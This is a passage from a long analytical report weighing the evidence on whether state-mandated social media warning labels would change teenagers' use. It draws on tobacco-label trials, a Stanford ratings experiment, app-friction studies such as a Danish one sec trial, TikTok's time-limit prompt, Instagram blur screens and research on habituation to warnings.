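The study covered only three schools, though, and pupils in one school share the same weather, timetable and fashions, so the 16,602 purchases make the estimates look more precise than they are. If anything else had changed the third school's buying habits that August, the calculation would have included that change in the effect of the posters. The researchers chose at random which of the two large schools got the warning, but they deliberately assigned the smallest school to the warning group. Nobody checked whether pupils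 bought sugary drinks on the way home instead.

Two earlier studies in Baltimore corner shops found that adolescents bought fewer sugary drinks when posters showed the calories, or how long it would take to walk or run them off. The posters were more informative than cautionary, and the studies compared sales with an earlier period in the same shops. In Chile, household purchases of sugary drinks fell by 24 per cent after the government required warning labels, but the same law restricted marketing to children and sales in schools. Chacón and colleagues say the effect of the labels cannot be separated from the effect of those restrictions.

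### From a pack or a bottle to an app

The first difference between apps and these products is how much a warning can truthfully claim. "Smoking causes fatal lung cancer" needs no qualification, but the state warnings about apps have to be hedged because the evidence behind them is mostly correlational. A teenager could take the hedging as a sign that the danger is small or that the state is being honest. Firmer wording would be easier to dispute, and Hall and colleagues' results suggest that warnings lose some of their effect when people think they are exaggerated.

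The tobacco trials also suggest that much of a warning's effect comes from the emotion it provokes, and the social media labels provoke little. A sentence about anxiety and depression is unlikely to upset anyone as much as a photograph of a gangrenous foot. States could make their labels more disturbing, but that would weaken their argument in court that the labels state plain facts. The American cigarette pictures drew this objection in court, where they were criticised as "unabashed attempts to evoke emotion", according to Hall and colleagues.

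It is also less clear how people should respond to a social media warning. A smoker can quit, and a pupil at a school counter can pick up a bottle of water. "Excessive use" of social media has no agreed threshold, and neither New York's nor California's text defines one. The decision is different too, because buying a drink takes a moment's thought and some money, whereas opening an app is free and often automatic.

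How often people see a warning may also matter. Smokers in Brewer's study could have seen theirs 600 times in a month. In Minnesota, a teenager who opens an app thirty times a day would see about 900 warnings a month. In New York, one who uses three apps for about an hour each a day would see about 90. A label on a phone is also visible mostly to the phone's owner, whereas other people can see a cigarette pack on a table. Smokers whose packs had pictures reported more conversations about the warning in the past week than those without, 1.8 against 1.2.

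The greatest difference between warnings on cigarettes and warnings on social media is in what counts as success. Every cigarette does some harm, so researchers can treat a forgone cigarette as a gain without following the smoker for thirty years. An hour on social media might include a quarrel, a dance tutorial and a talk with a friend who has moved away. If a label cut that hour in half, the effect on a teenager's health would depend on which half she gave up and what she did instead.

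## What teenagers say about social media warnings

Trials of warnings on cigarette packs and drinks give only indirect evidence of how teenagers will respond to a warning on an app. Anna Grummon, Thomas Robinson and colleagues at Stanford University asked 1,012 Americans aged 13 to 29, about half of them under 18, to rate social media warnings in an experiment published in *JAMA Health Forum* in September 2026. Participants rated every health warning as more discouraging than a notice about seat belts, according to Stanford University's *Warning labels could curb young people's social media use*. The experiment measured what young people thought of the messages, so it doesn't show whether they would use social media any less.

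### Fifteen messages on a mock Instagram page

The researchers wanted to know which harm a warning should name. They chose six topics: addiction, poor body image, lost sleep, depression and anxiety, harm to mental health in general, and the lack of proof that social media is safe for young people. Human experts wrote one warning on each topic, and the researchers had an AI system write another to see whether AI could improve the wording. Some of the warnings were blunt, such as "Using social media causes sleep problems. This is bad for your health." California's warning brought the total to 13.

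Two other messages served as comparisons. One suggested taking a break from the screen, much like a prompt TikTok shows, and was included because some companies have proposed using their own messages. The other was a control that encouraged people to wear seat belts.

Participants saw all fifteen messages in random order, displayed as if on an Instagram page. After each one, they answered "How much does this message discourage you from wanting to use social media?" on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("A great deal"). They also rated how much it increased their awareness of the harms.

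HealthDay (2026) reports the results as average differential effects, the differences between two messages' average ratings. On discouragement, the other messages scored 0.32 to 0.62 higher than the seat-belt notice. Most of the health warnings also scored 0.16 to 0.30 higher than the break prompt, but the addiction warning scored only 0.07 higher, which was not a clear difference. Because the same people rated every message, the differences should add up, so subtraction gives each message's approximate lead over the seat-belt notice.

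| Message | Lead over the seat-belt notice in discouraging use | Lead in raising awareness of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Break prompt | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Addiction warning | About 0.39 | At least 0.40 |
| Other health warnings, including California's | About 0.48 to 0.62 | About 0.40 to 0.63 |

These gaps appear to be in points on the five-point scale, so they are not comparable with the values of *d* in the tobacco studies. The strongest warning raised the average by 0.62 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart. That could be a rise from about 1.5 to 2.1 or from about 3.0 to 3.6, so the gap does not show how discouraged anyone felt.

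The break prompt's lead was about half that of the strongest health warning, even though it mentioned no harm. The ratings may therefore partly reflect the suggestion to stop, which every warning at least implies. The health information seems to have added something, but less than the comparison with seat belts suggests.

In the Stanford experiment, the addiction warning raised awareness more than the break prompt did, but it was barely more discouraging. Pepper and colleagues found a similar pattern with cigarettes, where boys thought a warning about addiction was much less discouraging than one about lung cancer. Young people may accept that an app is hard to stop using without seeing that as a reason to use it less. The Stanford warning said that social media can be addictive, so the result doesn't show how teenagers would react to a label accusing a company of making it addictive.

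Warnings about mental health in general and about depression and anxiety received the highest ratings. Grummon said the data could not show why, but she speculated that people recognise these harms and think, "I can see that happening to my friends or to me".

California's text was rated about as highly as the other health warnings, even though it is longer and concedes that social media may benefit some young users. Robinson said it was "not the message we would have designed", but that its drafters had meant it to survive legal scrutiny. The result is useful to legislators because a hedged sentence is easier to defend in court than a flat statement that social media causes sleep problems. The experiment did not include New York's text, or Minnesota's, which the state adopted six months after the survey.

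Teenagers and young adults gave similar ratings, although the researchers had suspected they would differ. This is some evidence that teenagers don't dismiss such warnings more readily than people in their twenties do. But the experiment grouped 13-year-olds with 17-year-olds, and an average for all teenagers would hide differences between younger and older ones. Grandpre's experiment and the Korean surveys suggest that responses to health messages change over the school years.

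### What fifteen ratings from one person can show

The registration, as reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Reactions to Social Media Warning Labels Among Teens and Young Adults*, describes a within-subjects experiment, in which every participant rates all fifteen messages. Some people give higher ratings than others across the board, but because each person rates every message, these habits largely cancel out when the messages are compared. The messages appear in random order, so boredom doesn't always lower the ratings of the same one. With about 15,000 ratings for each question, the researchers could detect differences they would probably have missed with separate groups of the same total size.

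The weakness is that participants could easily see what the researchers were comparing. A teenager asked how much a notice about seat belts discourages her from wanting to use social media can sensibly answer only that it doesn't. A warning about social media could therefore score higher just because it is about social media. The break prompt is a fairer comparison because it is also about social media, but many participants had already read several warnings about depression and sleep by the time they reached it.

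The control also complicates comparisons between groups. ScholarPeer's *Social Media Warnings Outdo Platforms' Own Screen-Time Nudges* (2026) reports that the warnings' effects differed by gender and by how much people used social media, but that this was because the groups rated the neutral message differently. If heavy users rated the seat-belt notice lower than light users did, for example, the warnings would seem to work better on heavy users even if both groups found the warnings equally discouraging.

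Like Pepper and colleagues' experiment, this one could not have detected a backfire, because a teenager unmoved by a warning and one who wanted to open Instagram to defy it would both answer 1. Suppose a warning makes 100 of 1,000 teenagers keener on the app and they all answer 1, while the other 900 give it an average of 2.3. The overall average is 2.17. If the seat-belt notice averages 1.5, the warning would look like a success even though it backfired for 100 teenagers.

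Questions about reactance would have helped to find them. Syfrah (2025), which includes a later copy of the registration, lists only two outcomes, ratings of discouragement and awareness taken immediately after each message, and omits reactance and time spent on social media. The researchers may have left reactance out to keep the survey short, since the usual seven ratings of anger and negative thoughts, asked about each of fifteen messages, would have added 105 questions. A separate experiment on two or three of the best warnings could include these ratings with only 14 to 21 more questions.

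Participants rated how much each warning increased their awareness, but they took no test of knowledge. The ratings therefore don't establish that the warnings boosted people's knowledge of the risks, as Stanford University's account says. Someone who already knew that social media can disturb sleep might give a high rating because the warning reminded them of it. The ratings also don't settle Rodgers's objection that teenagers have heard it all before, though they do suggest that young people don't regard the warnings as empty.

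Some accounts of the experiment claim more than it measured. Robinson said that participants felt the warnings "would reduce their social media use", but the survey had asked about *wanting* to use it. Peseckyte's article for Euronews was headlined *Health warnings could reduce youth's hours spent on social media*, but participants did not report their hours. A warning can also affect desire and behavior differently. In Bushman's cream cheese study, the warning changed students' choices but not their desires. If social media warnings work the same way, the ratings could understate their effect. The ratings could also overstate it, because a teenager may want to scroll less and still reach for her phone out of habit.

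### How well ratings predict behaviour

Researchers rely on perceived effectiveness because it takes fewer participants and less time to measure than behaviour. A trial measuring how fifteen messages affect behaviour would need fifteen groups, each large enough to show small differences in use, whereas one group can rate all fifteen messages in a single sitting. Baig (2021) accepts this argument where nobody has data on behaviour, but warns that "little is definitively known" about how closely ratings track a message's effect on behaviour.

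One difficulty is that researchers ask for different kinds of rating. Baig distinguishes ratings of how persuasive a message seems from ratings of how likely it is to affect behaviour. A teenager might find a warning clear and convincing but not expect it to change her behaviour. The Stanford question is closer to the second kind, since it is about the message's effect on each person's own wish to use social media.

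Supporters of ratings often cite a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. The figure comes from *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007), which pooled 40 results. The correlation is moderate, since 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But it concerns attitudes, not behaviour, and the researchers had adjusted it upwards to allow for imprecise questionnaires.

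Evidence on later behaviour is weaker. Seth Noar and other researchers combined six studies that followed people after they had rated anti-smoking messages. The ratings correlated at 0.26 with people's intentions to quit and at 0.20 with what they did about quitting, which means the ratings account for about 4 per cent of the variation in behaviour. Smokers who found the messages effective were a little more likely to act, but a person's rating would hardly help predict what they did next.

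Even this modest link may not mean that the messages changed anyone. A smoker who already plans to quit is likely to find an anti-smoking message convincing and likely to quit with or without it. The Alvaro study of marijuana advertisements had the same problem.

These correlations come from comparing people, but a legislator has to compare messages, and the two comparisons can give very different answers. For example, suppose that some teenagers want to cut down and others don't, and that researchers show each of two labels to a separate group containing both kinds.

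| Label and group | Average rating | Fall in daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Label A, wants to cut down | 5 | 20 minutes |
| Label A, does not | 3 | None |
| Label B, wants to cut down | 4 | 30 minutes |
| Label B, does not | 2 | 10 minutes |

Teenagers rate Label A higher than Label B (4 on average, against 3), but Label B cuts use by twice as much (20 minutes, against 10). A legislator who relied on the ratings would therefore choose the label that reduces use less, even though higher ratings go with bigger falls in use across the four rows (a correlation of 0.6).

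In a 2018 review, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared 151 pairs of messages to see whether the one people rated higher also worked better. It did 58 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. Other researchers have disputed how much weight to give the review. If its figures are right, though, the ranking of topics in the Stanford experiment is a weak basis for writing a law, particularly among the stronger warnings, whose scores were close together.

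A better shortcut than asking people to judge messages is to show different messages to randomly assigned groups and compare the groups' attitudes or intentions. This still avoids waiting to measure behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* examined 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effectiveness of the variations was "strikingly similar" whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The shortcut can identify the better of two messages and still exaggerate how much either will do, so this finding is compatible with the tobacco trials, where pictures had a much smaller effect on intentions on smokers' own packs than on a researcher's screen.

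The next experiment on social media warnings could therefore randomly assign teenagers to see a single label, a break prompt or a blank panel, and then ask how long they intend to spend on the app that evening. Teenagers would have no seat-belt notice to compare with the label. They could also say they planned to spend longer than usual, so the trial could detect a backfire.

### What teenagers want from their phones

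How teenagers react to a label probably depends on whether they already want to follow its advice. *The Only Place I Feel Understood* (2026), a survey of adolescents, young adults and caregivers that looked partly at young people with eating disorders, found that the young people viewed social media positively overall but also reported seeing harmful content. One had seen people "brag about binge eating", and another had an app that locked their other apps at 7:30 "so I'm actually able to sleep".

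Many of the adolescents wanted to spend less time on social media. The survey compares this with an earlier finding that 36 per cent of teenagers thought they spent too much time on it. A warning matches what those teenagers already think, so reactance theory gives little reason to expect them to resist it. The rest did not say they spent too much time on social media, so they are more likely to see a warning as interference or as meant for other people.

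The survey's title suggests another risk. Some young people may value social media because they find understanding there that they don't find elsewhere, and a label calling it harmful could make them feel worse about a source of support. Such a teenager might truthfully answer that the message discouraged her a great deal, which would count as a success on the Stanford questions.

Other research on young people's views is at an early stage. *Teen Perceptions of Social Media Warning Labels* (2026), a poster presented at a George Washington University research day in the spring, used a mix of research methods to study how teenagers see the labels.

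### What parents might do

The warnings are also meant for parents. Bauer-Kahan wrote in an email to Tech Policy Press, which published Ratnam's article, that the labels are "designed to educate both minors and parents". But because her law and New York's let platforms exempt adults, most parents in those states would see the warning mainly by looking at a child's phone. Parents in Minnesota are the most likely to see the label on their own screens.

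The best-known figure on parents' plans, the 76 per cent that Murthy cited, came from a survey of Latino parents, so it may not hold for American parents in general. Parents will also find it hard to say no when asked whether an official health warning would make them more careful.

Even if parents did act, teenagers might not use social media any less. In *The Only Place I Feel Understood*, about half of the caregivers used parental controls, but this made no difference to the time young people spent on social media. This is only a comparison within a survey, and parents may turn to controls when a child is already using an app heavily, which would hide any reduction from the controls. Parents' limits can also provoke resistance, as the 2015 study of restrictions on American teenagers' media suggested.

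*Should social media have a warning label?*, from the newsletter technosapiens, describes how a warning could backfire through parents. It argues that social media does not cause a mental health problem in the vast majority of healthy children, and that parents are unlikely to learn this from a short label. Parents who keep reading that an app is damaging their children, with no advice on what to do, might become more anxious without becoming more effective. The article also suggests that the warning could become a self-fulfilling prophecy for teenagers. A girl who opens Snapchat to message a friend and repeatedly reads that the app harms her mental health might start to see an ordinary bad mood as a symptom.

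This is only a worry so far, but researchers could test it. They could randomly assign families to see a label, a label with practical advice, or neither, then ask parents what they did and teenagers how they felt. The label with advice is worth testing because Minnesota's final text left out the practical tips. If parents need advice to act usefully on their alarm, the state has removed the part most likely to help.

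### Trials that measure use

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have measured how much teenagers, or anyone else, use social media after seeing a health warning on it. The Stanford researchers describe such a test as the next step.

Similar trials already exist for vaping. In *Examining the Longitudinal Relationship between Perceived and Actual Message Effectiveness*, Ma, Gottfredson O'Shea and colleagues randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either vaping prevention advertisements from *The Real Cost* or control videos. The adolescents watched again on later visits over three weeks and completed a survey each time. This design lets researchers check adolescents' ratings of the advertisements against the advertisements' effects relative to the control group. A social media trial could also use the records phones already keep of time spent in each app,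 instead of relying on what teenagers remember or choose to admit.

Such a trial would need to copy how the laws deliver the warning as well as its wording. Participants in the Stanford experiment read each warning because that was their task, but on a teenager's phone the same warning will appear before whatever she opened the app to see. Grummon similarly says that warnings for cigarettes and drinks sit on the product, whereas the social media laws describe what are "basically pop-ups". She says researchers still need to find out how that changes behaviour.

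## What happens when a message interrupts use

A pop-up can change what a teenager does even if she never reads it, because she can't reach the feed until it goes away. Researchers who study phone habits call this kind of obstacle a design friction. A cigarette warning doesn't create one, since a smoker can light up without looking at the pack. The evidence on friction is fairly thin. *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, a review, covered 32 studies, and only 5 of them used it. But several experiments tested interruptions with no health warning in them, so they show how much of a label's effect could come from the interruption alone.

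### From reflex to decision

People often open an app out of habit. A bored teenager on a bus may be watching TikTok before she has thought about whether she wants to. Researchers estimate that self-control problems account for as much as 31 per cent of the time adults spend on social media, according to the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). Other use is deliberate, as when she opens Snapchat to answer a friend.

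Friction, such as a screen that delays a teenager for a few seconds after she taps an app's icon, makes her decide whether to continue or leave. The pause may also lead her to open the app less over time, if she notices how often she had no reason to open it. A prompt that appears while she is scrolling requires the same decision, but stopping then means giving up the next video.

An app called one sec, much like the one Olivia Kanavati uses, creates this kind of pause. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* that users choose which apps it applies to. When they try to open one, they see a short animation, usually for six seconds, followed by buttons to continue or dismiss the attempt.

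In 2023 David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen published a six-week test of one sec, an app founded by Riedel that interrupts users when they try to open certain other apps. On average, the 280 participants gave up on 36 per cent of their attempts after the interruption. By the sixth week they were also making 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57 per cent. But the researchers compared users with their own first week, and people who install an app to curb their phone use may be about to cut down anyway.

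The same researchers then tested the parts of the prompt separately in an online experiment in which 500 people chose whether to watch real social media clips. The option to dismiss a clip reduced viewing most, followed by the delay, while a message encouraging people to think about their choice had no effect. This is the most direct evidence that an interruption can reduce viewing without persuasive words, although the message tested was not a health warning.

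A message may still help if it makes people think about their own purpose. Haliburton and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked people why they were opening Facebook and later reminded them of their answer. This seemed to reduce the time they spent there and the number of visits. In another experiment, people used their phones less after a prompt to think about what they would do afterwards.

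### A six-second wait for Danish teenagers

The best evidence on teenagers comes from a trial that the Danish authority ran with the makers of the app one sec in late 2024. The authority recruited volunteers aged 13 to 17 through schools and a survey panel, and analysed data from 269 of them. For two weeks the app only recorded their social media use, which averaged 3 hours and 19 minutes a day. The authority then randomly assigned each teenager to one of three kinds of prompt for four weeks.

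| | Waiting group | Planning group | Reflection group |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the teenager had to do | Take a deep breath for six seconds | Set a time limit for the visit | Choose a reason for opening the app and a current feeling |
| When the prompt appeared | Every opening | Every opening, and again at the limit | Every fifth opening |
| Opening prompts after which the teenager left | 28% | 23% | 14% |
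| Change in number of visits | −59% | −38% | About −8% on weekdays |
| Change in daily time | −36% | −31% | Little change |

For a teenager who spent three hours a day on social media, the wait cut use by about 65 minutes a day. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, another analysis of the same trial, reports slightly larger reductions of 38 per cent for waiting and 34 per cent for planning.

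Most of the reduction seems to have come from teenagers no longer trying to open the apps. Before the prompts began, the typical participant made about 50 visits a day. The waiting group then saw 76,922 prompts, or about 30 per person per day, and left after about eight of them. So participants stopped attempting about 20 visits a day, more than twice as many as the prompts stopped. This calculation is rough, partly because the app did not interrupt anyone who returned within a minute. But a label that most teenagers click past could still reduce their use. The waiting group continued to the app after 72 per cent of the prompts, and their total time still fell by more than a third.

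Their visits also became 40 per cent longer on average. Some teenagers may have stayed longer because leaving meant another wait when they came back. The average would also rise if they made fewer short visits. For example, a teenager who makes six one-minute checks and four eight-minute visits a day averages 3.8 minutes a visit. If she drops five of the checks, her average rises to 6.6 minutes, although none of her visits has become longer. The authority's figures don't show how much each explanation contributed, but any tendency to stay longer was too weak to cancel the time saved.

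Participants in every group reported no clear change in their satisfaction with social media, wellbeing, sense of social connection or fear of missing out, though only 208 completed the final survey. The trial therefore provides no evidence that cutting an hour a day made them feel worse or happier. The gap between their last use at night and first use in the morning grew by about 15 minutes in the waiting group and slightly more in the planning group. The authority treats this as only potential sleep, since a teenager who has closed TikTok may be watching television.

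Ten per cent of the waiting group and 5 per cent of the planning group described taking part as a negative experience. They complained mostly about delays when they wanted to reply to someone quickly, since an interruption holds up a message to a friend as long as it holds up aimless scrolling. "It was stressful that I could not access [social media] faster," one wrote.

In the planning group, teenagers with low self-control cut their use by 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those with high self-control. Heavy users cut back most in both the waiting and planning groups, although some of that drop was probably chance, since people tend to use their phones less after an unusually heavy fortnight.

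The trial had no group that went without prompts during the four weeks, so the percentages compare each group with its own earlier use. The reflection group is a rough substitute for one. Its use barely changed, so the season and the experience of being monitored are unlikely to have caused the large reductions in the other two groups. This does not show that reflection is useless, because the reflection group saw only about half as many prompts as the waiting group. The app also recorded only the social media apps that participants had linked to it, so some of the missing hour may have gone to a laptop or another app.

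### How much a state label would interrupt

Minnesota's label is the closest to the Danish prompts, because it appears every time users open the app and makes them choose between leaving and continuing. It has no minimum display time, but the Danish planning group could also enter the app as soon as they had set a limit and confirmed, and they still cut their use by almost a third. Minnesota's label might have a weaker effect, because setting a limit takes more thought than tapping a button to acknowledge a risk.

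The daily labels in New York and California would interrupt far fewer visits. A teenager who used TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram would see three a day, while the typical Danish participant made about 50 visits. If she left after 28 per cent of the labels, as the waiting group did after its prompts, she would skip less than one visit a day. The average Danish visit lasted 3 minutes and 42 seconds, so the labels would cut her use by about three minutes out of 199, or 1.5 per cent. Her use might fall further if the labels made her open the apps less at other times, but three interruptions a day would probably disrupt a habit less than thirty would.

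The longer labels interrupt use after three hours, so the Danish reminders, which appear at the end of a planned visit, are a better comparison for them. When participants reached their own limit, they could leave or do a small task, such as tracing a pattern, and set a new limit. They left 44 per cent of the time. Some of them would have stopped at about that moment anyway, since TikTok visits lasted less than six minutes on average. Participants reached their limit, and so saw the reminder, in only about one visit in ten.

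### TikTok's prompt after an hour

TikTok tested a prompt that appears during use on its teenage users. Users under 18 who reach 60 minutes in a day have to enter a passcode to continue, according to KEYT, a California television station. The test results became public through a lawsuit by Kentucky. According to NPR's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024), Kentucky Public Radio published excerpts from redacted parts of the complaint, and a judge then sealed the whole document.

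The prompts cut teenagers' average time on TikTok from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a drop of 1.4 per cent, according to the complaint quoted in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The average may include teenagers who never reached an hour and so never saw the prompt. If half of all the teenagers reached an hour, the drop among that half would be about three minutes, which is still small.

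TikTok may not have wanted a larger effect. Kentucky alleges that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers cut their use by more than 10 per cent, which would have brought the average below 98 minutes. One project manager described the goal as "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", according to OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024). In a statement quoted by TheBlaze, TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. TikTok did not address the figure of a minute and a half in that reply.

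TikTok's result is evidence that a prompt imposed on teenagers can fail without backfiring, at least on average. It is weaker evidence about the state labels. Entering a passcode takes a moment, whereas the long labels in New York and California delay the user for thirty seconds, though they appear two hours later. The published excerpts also don't include the length of TikTok's experiment or the number of teenagers who turned the limit off.

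Prompts during use can work better when people set the limit themselves. In a randomised trial of an app called Wellspent, people chose their own limits for the apps they found most problematic, and a full-screen message encouraged them to stop when they reached one. They spent less time on those apps than a control group did, according to *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*. Their scores for problematic smartphone use also improved, but those for problematic social media use did not.

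A stronger obstacle to using an app is not always better. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a systematic review in which locking people out of apps reduced use more than sending them notifications, but often frustrated them. *Gradual Interventions* warns that people easily ignore a weak obstacle, but that resistance to an intrusive one can make it less effective over time. It cites an experiment by Lu and other researchers, who made taps and swipes slightly harder. In a five-week trial with 42 people, this reduced time on the chosen apps by 15.6 per cent more than a timed lockout did, and frustrated people less.

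### Blurred images on Instagram

Instagram blurs some images behind a warning that they may be upsetting. Unlike a break reminder, this screen hides a particular image, which gives people a reason to be curious. Victoria Bridgland, Melanie Takarangi and others at Flinders University in Australia have studied whether people look anyway.

*Warning screens fail to deter Instagram users from seeing graphic content* (Flinders University, 2023) describes the researchers' first two studies, in which some people said how likely they would be to uncover a blurred image and others then chose whether to uncover one. Between 80 and 85 per cent wanted to uncover it or did so. For *To look or not to look* (2024), Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi placed a series of screens among neutral and positive pictures in a mock feed. Most people uncovered the first image, and 53 per cent uncovered all of them. People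 with more severe symptoms of depression or similar problems were no more likely to avoid the images, although the screens are partly meant to protect them.

Young people report the same behaviour outside the laboratory. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the warnings they saw about distressing content. Nearly 90 per cent of those who saw a warning still viewed the content, most often citing curiosity. Bridgland told PsyPost that laboratory studies are "inherently coercive", whereas people in daily life have no obligation to look. The diaries therefore help confirm the laboratory findings, but they depend on people noticing and remembering warnings, and they give no direct evidence about 13-year-olds.

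These figures don't show that the screens attract people. Without a screen, everyone who scrolled to the image would have seen it, so if 85 per cent uncover it, the screen has kept 15 per cent from seeing it. To show a forbidden-fruit effect, researchers would need to find that people seek out an image more when it is covered, for example by choosing it more often from a set of thumbnails. People who tap through may also look at an image for longer than they would have while scrolling past, but a count of taps doesn't measure that.

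Research on trigger warnings more generally does include comparisons with no warning. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (2023) combined every experimental study its search found. In some studies, warnings made no difference to whether people engaged with negative material, and in others they increased engagement under specific circumstances. So warnings can attract people to distressing content, but there's no good evidence that they usually do.

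Curiosity explains much of why people tap to uncover a screened image. In experiments for the doctoral thesis *Beyond the blur*, Simister (2024) found that wanting information was the reason people endorsed most strongly for uncovering an image. They uncovered images more often when the screen did not describe what was behind it, as on Instagram, than when it did. This supports the view that some labels attract people by withholding information, in which case a more informative label should attract them less. A brief description did not make people more anxious, but in a related experiment a detailed one did.

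The screens can also do harm by making people more anxious. PsyPost (2024) reports three studies by the Flinders researchers in which this happened even when no image followed. Seeing a screen first did not make the images any less upsetting. This report counts that as a backfire because people felt worse without any benefit, though the studies measured passing feelings rather than lasting harm. Simister found that instructions on how to handle the emotion, such as thinking about something else, did reduce distress.

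Some people still find the screens useful. In *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, participants described blurring and warnings as a way to choose whether to look. One said, "I scroll past". These interviews are compatible with the experiments, because an experiment could find no average difference between vulnerable people and others even if a few vulnerable people relied on the screens.

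A warning that people can dismiss with a single tap does little to stop them when they want what is behind it, and this also applies to a label on a whole app.

### Chosen prompts and imposed ones

Most of the evidence that friction reduces use comes from people who wanted to use their phones less. The 1,039 people in Haliburton and colleagues' study had all installed the one sec app themselves, and they used it for 13 weeks on average. They tried to open the guarded apps less often over time. When they took breaks from the prompts, their use seemed to rise, and it fell again when they switched the prompts back on. This suggests that the prompts caused some of the reduction, although people may have taken breaks when they wanted to use their phones more.

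The Danish teenagers volunteered and received a gift card worth about €54 for finishing the study, but they were randomly assigned to prompts to wait, plan or reflect. The type of prompt therefore probably caused the differences between the groups. The study does not show how teenagers who would never volunteer would react, and those who hate interruptions are unlikely to sign up for six weeks of monitoring.

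*one sec for youth* (Grüning, Riedel and colleagues, 2024), a report by the app's makers on a government-funded project, describes a split among German teenagers. Some used the prompts consistently and clearly cut their screen time, while others switched them off or found ways around them. The report gives no figures for either group. It concludes that teenagers accept such a tool only if they see it as support rather than control, and the makers avoided moralising language for that reason. This puts a state label at a disadvantage, since teenagers could see it as control.

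Interrupting teenagers as they open an app can probably disrupt the habit even when the label is imposed, at least for those who already want to cut down. The effect would probably be smaller than in the Danish study. About 36 per cent of teenagers in the survey mentioned earlier thought they spent too much time on social media. If they responded to a label at every opening as the Danish waiting group did, and nobody else responded, average use would fall by about 13 per cent. Annoyance could make the reduction smaller, and teenagers who have never thought about their use might add to it.

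The Danish study found that prompts did not reduce wellbeing, but this is also less certain for required labels, because participants who found the wait unbearable could leave the study, and about 8 per cent dropped out. The results on blurred images apply more directly to required warnings, since Instagram imposes those screens and the people in the diary study had not asked for the warnings they saw.

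Teenagers also can't switch off a required label when they lose motivation, as users of one sec can. But they can avoid it by moving to a service the law doesn't cover, and researchers who measured only the labelled apps would count that as a success.

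## What repetition does to a warning

Most experiments on warnings last a few minutes or weeks, but the state laws would repeat the same text for as long as a teenager keeps using the app. People tend to respond less to a message the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain habituation with a theory from 1970. When people first see something, they form a mental model of it, and they unknowingly compare what they see later with that model. If the two match, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the thing itself. The theory implies that changing how a message looks can restore attention, because the message no longer matches the model, and so can pausing it long enough for people to forget the model.

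### An illustration: one app, 600 labels a month

Suppose a 15-year-old in Minnesota opens Instagram 20 times a day. State law requires a label at every opening, so she would see it 600 times in 30 days. The Minnesota Department of Health's text is 49 words long and takes about 12 seconds to read at four words a second, so reading it every time would take her about two hours a month. If she learned to tap through it in a second, all 600 labels would take ten minutes. In New York, if she used Instagram for less than three hours a day, she would see 30 labels a month, and each would stay up for ten seconds whether or not she read it.

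A pack-a-day smoker can see the warning on the pack many times a day. In *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, a four-week trial, the researchers thought it unlikely that a smoker would respond to the 599th warning as to the first. They still expected a lasting benefit, because a warning that upset smokers early on might leave them better informed after the upset had faded. A repeated warning can therefore remain useful if what people learned from it lasts.

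### How quickly people stop looking

The most direct measurements come from computer security. Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and others scanned people's brains as they looked at warnings about unsafe software. Activity in the areas that process vision showed a "dramatic drop" after only the second viewing and kept falling, according to the abstract Schneier reproduces in *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) notes that the response also weakened more for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software.

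Vance and colleagues then scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eye movements. Some warnings appeared four times a day in the same form. Others changed each time, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol or jiggling. Participants' eyes rested on an average of 9.1 points in a warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The drop was smaller for the warnings that changed.

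The researchers' estimates imply that participants looked at about 0.8 fewer points over each day's four viewings and regained about 0.4, or roughly half, after a night without warnings. Participants had to rate how serious every warning was, so they could not ignore any of them. Teenagers don't have to rate the warnings they see, so their attention could fall much further.

Vance and colleagues also tested whether people stop obeying a warning. They asked students to install and rank three apps a day on their own phones for 15 weekdays, using an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as letting an app delete their photos, and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many apps with those permissions.

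The 102 students who stayed in the study saw an average of about 71 warnings each. Those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps at first and 55 per cent at the end. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, the figure fell from 87 to 76 per cent. The researchers assigned students to the two groups at random, so the changing design probably caused most of the difference between them.

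After three weeks of increasingly ignoring the warnings, students still rated their concern about the risky permissions at 6 out of 7 on average. They seem to have stopped acting on the warnings even though they still cared about the risks.

Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. A teenager could learn the same lesson, because opening Instagram once rarely does visible harm.

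At 20 openings a day, the Minnesota teenager would see her 71st label on the fourth day. In New York, she would take more than two months to see that many, with a night's rest between labels. In the field experiment, students were more likely to reject a risky app when they had not seen a warning for at least a day, although chance would produce a difference that large about one time in seventeen. If breaks do help, each New York label should keep more of its effect than each Minnesota label.

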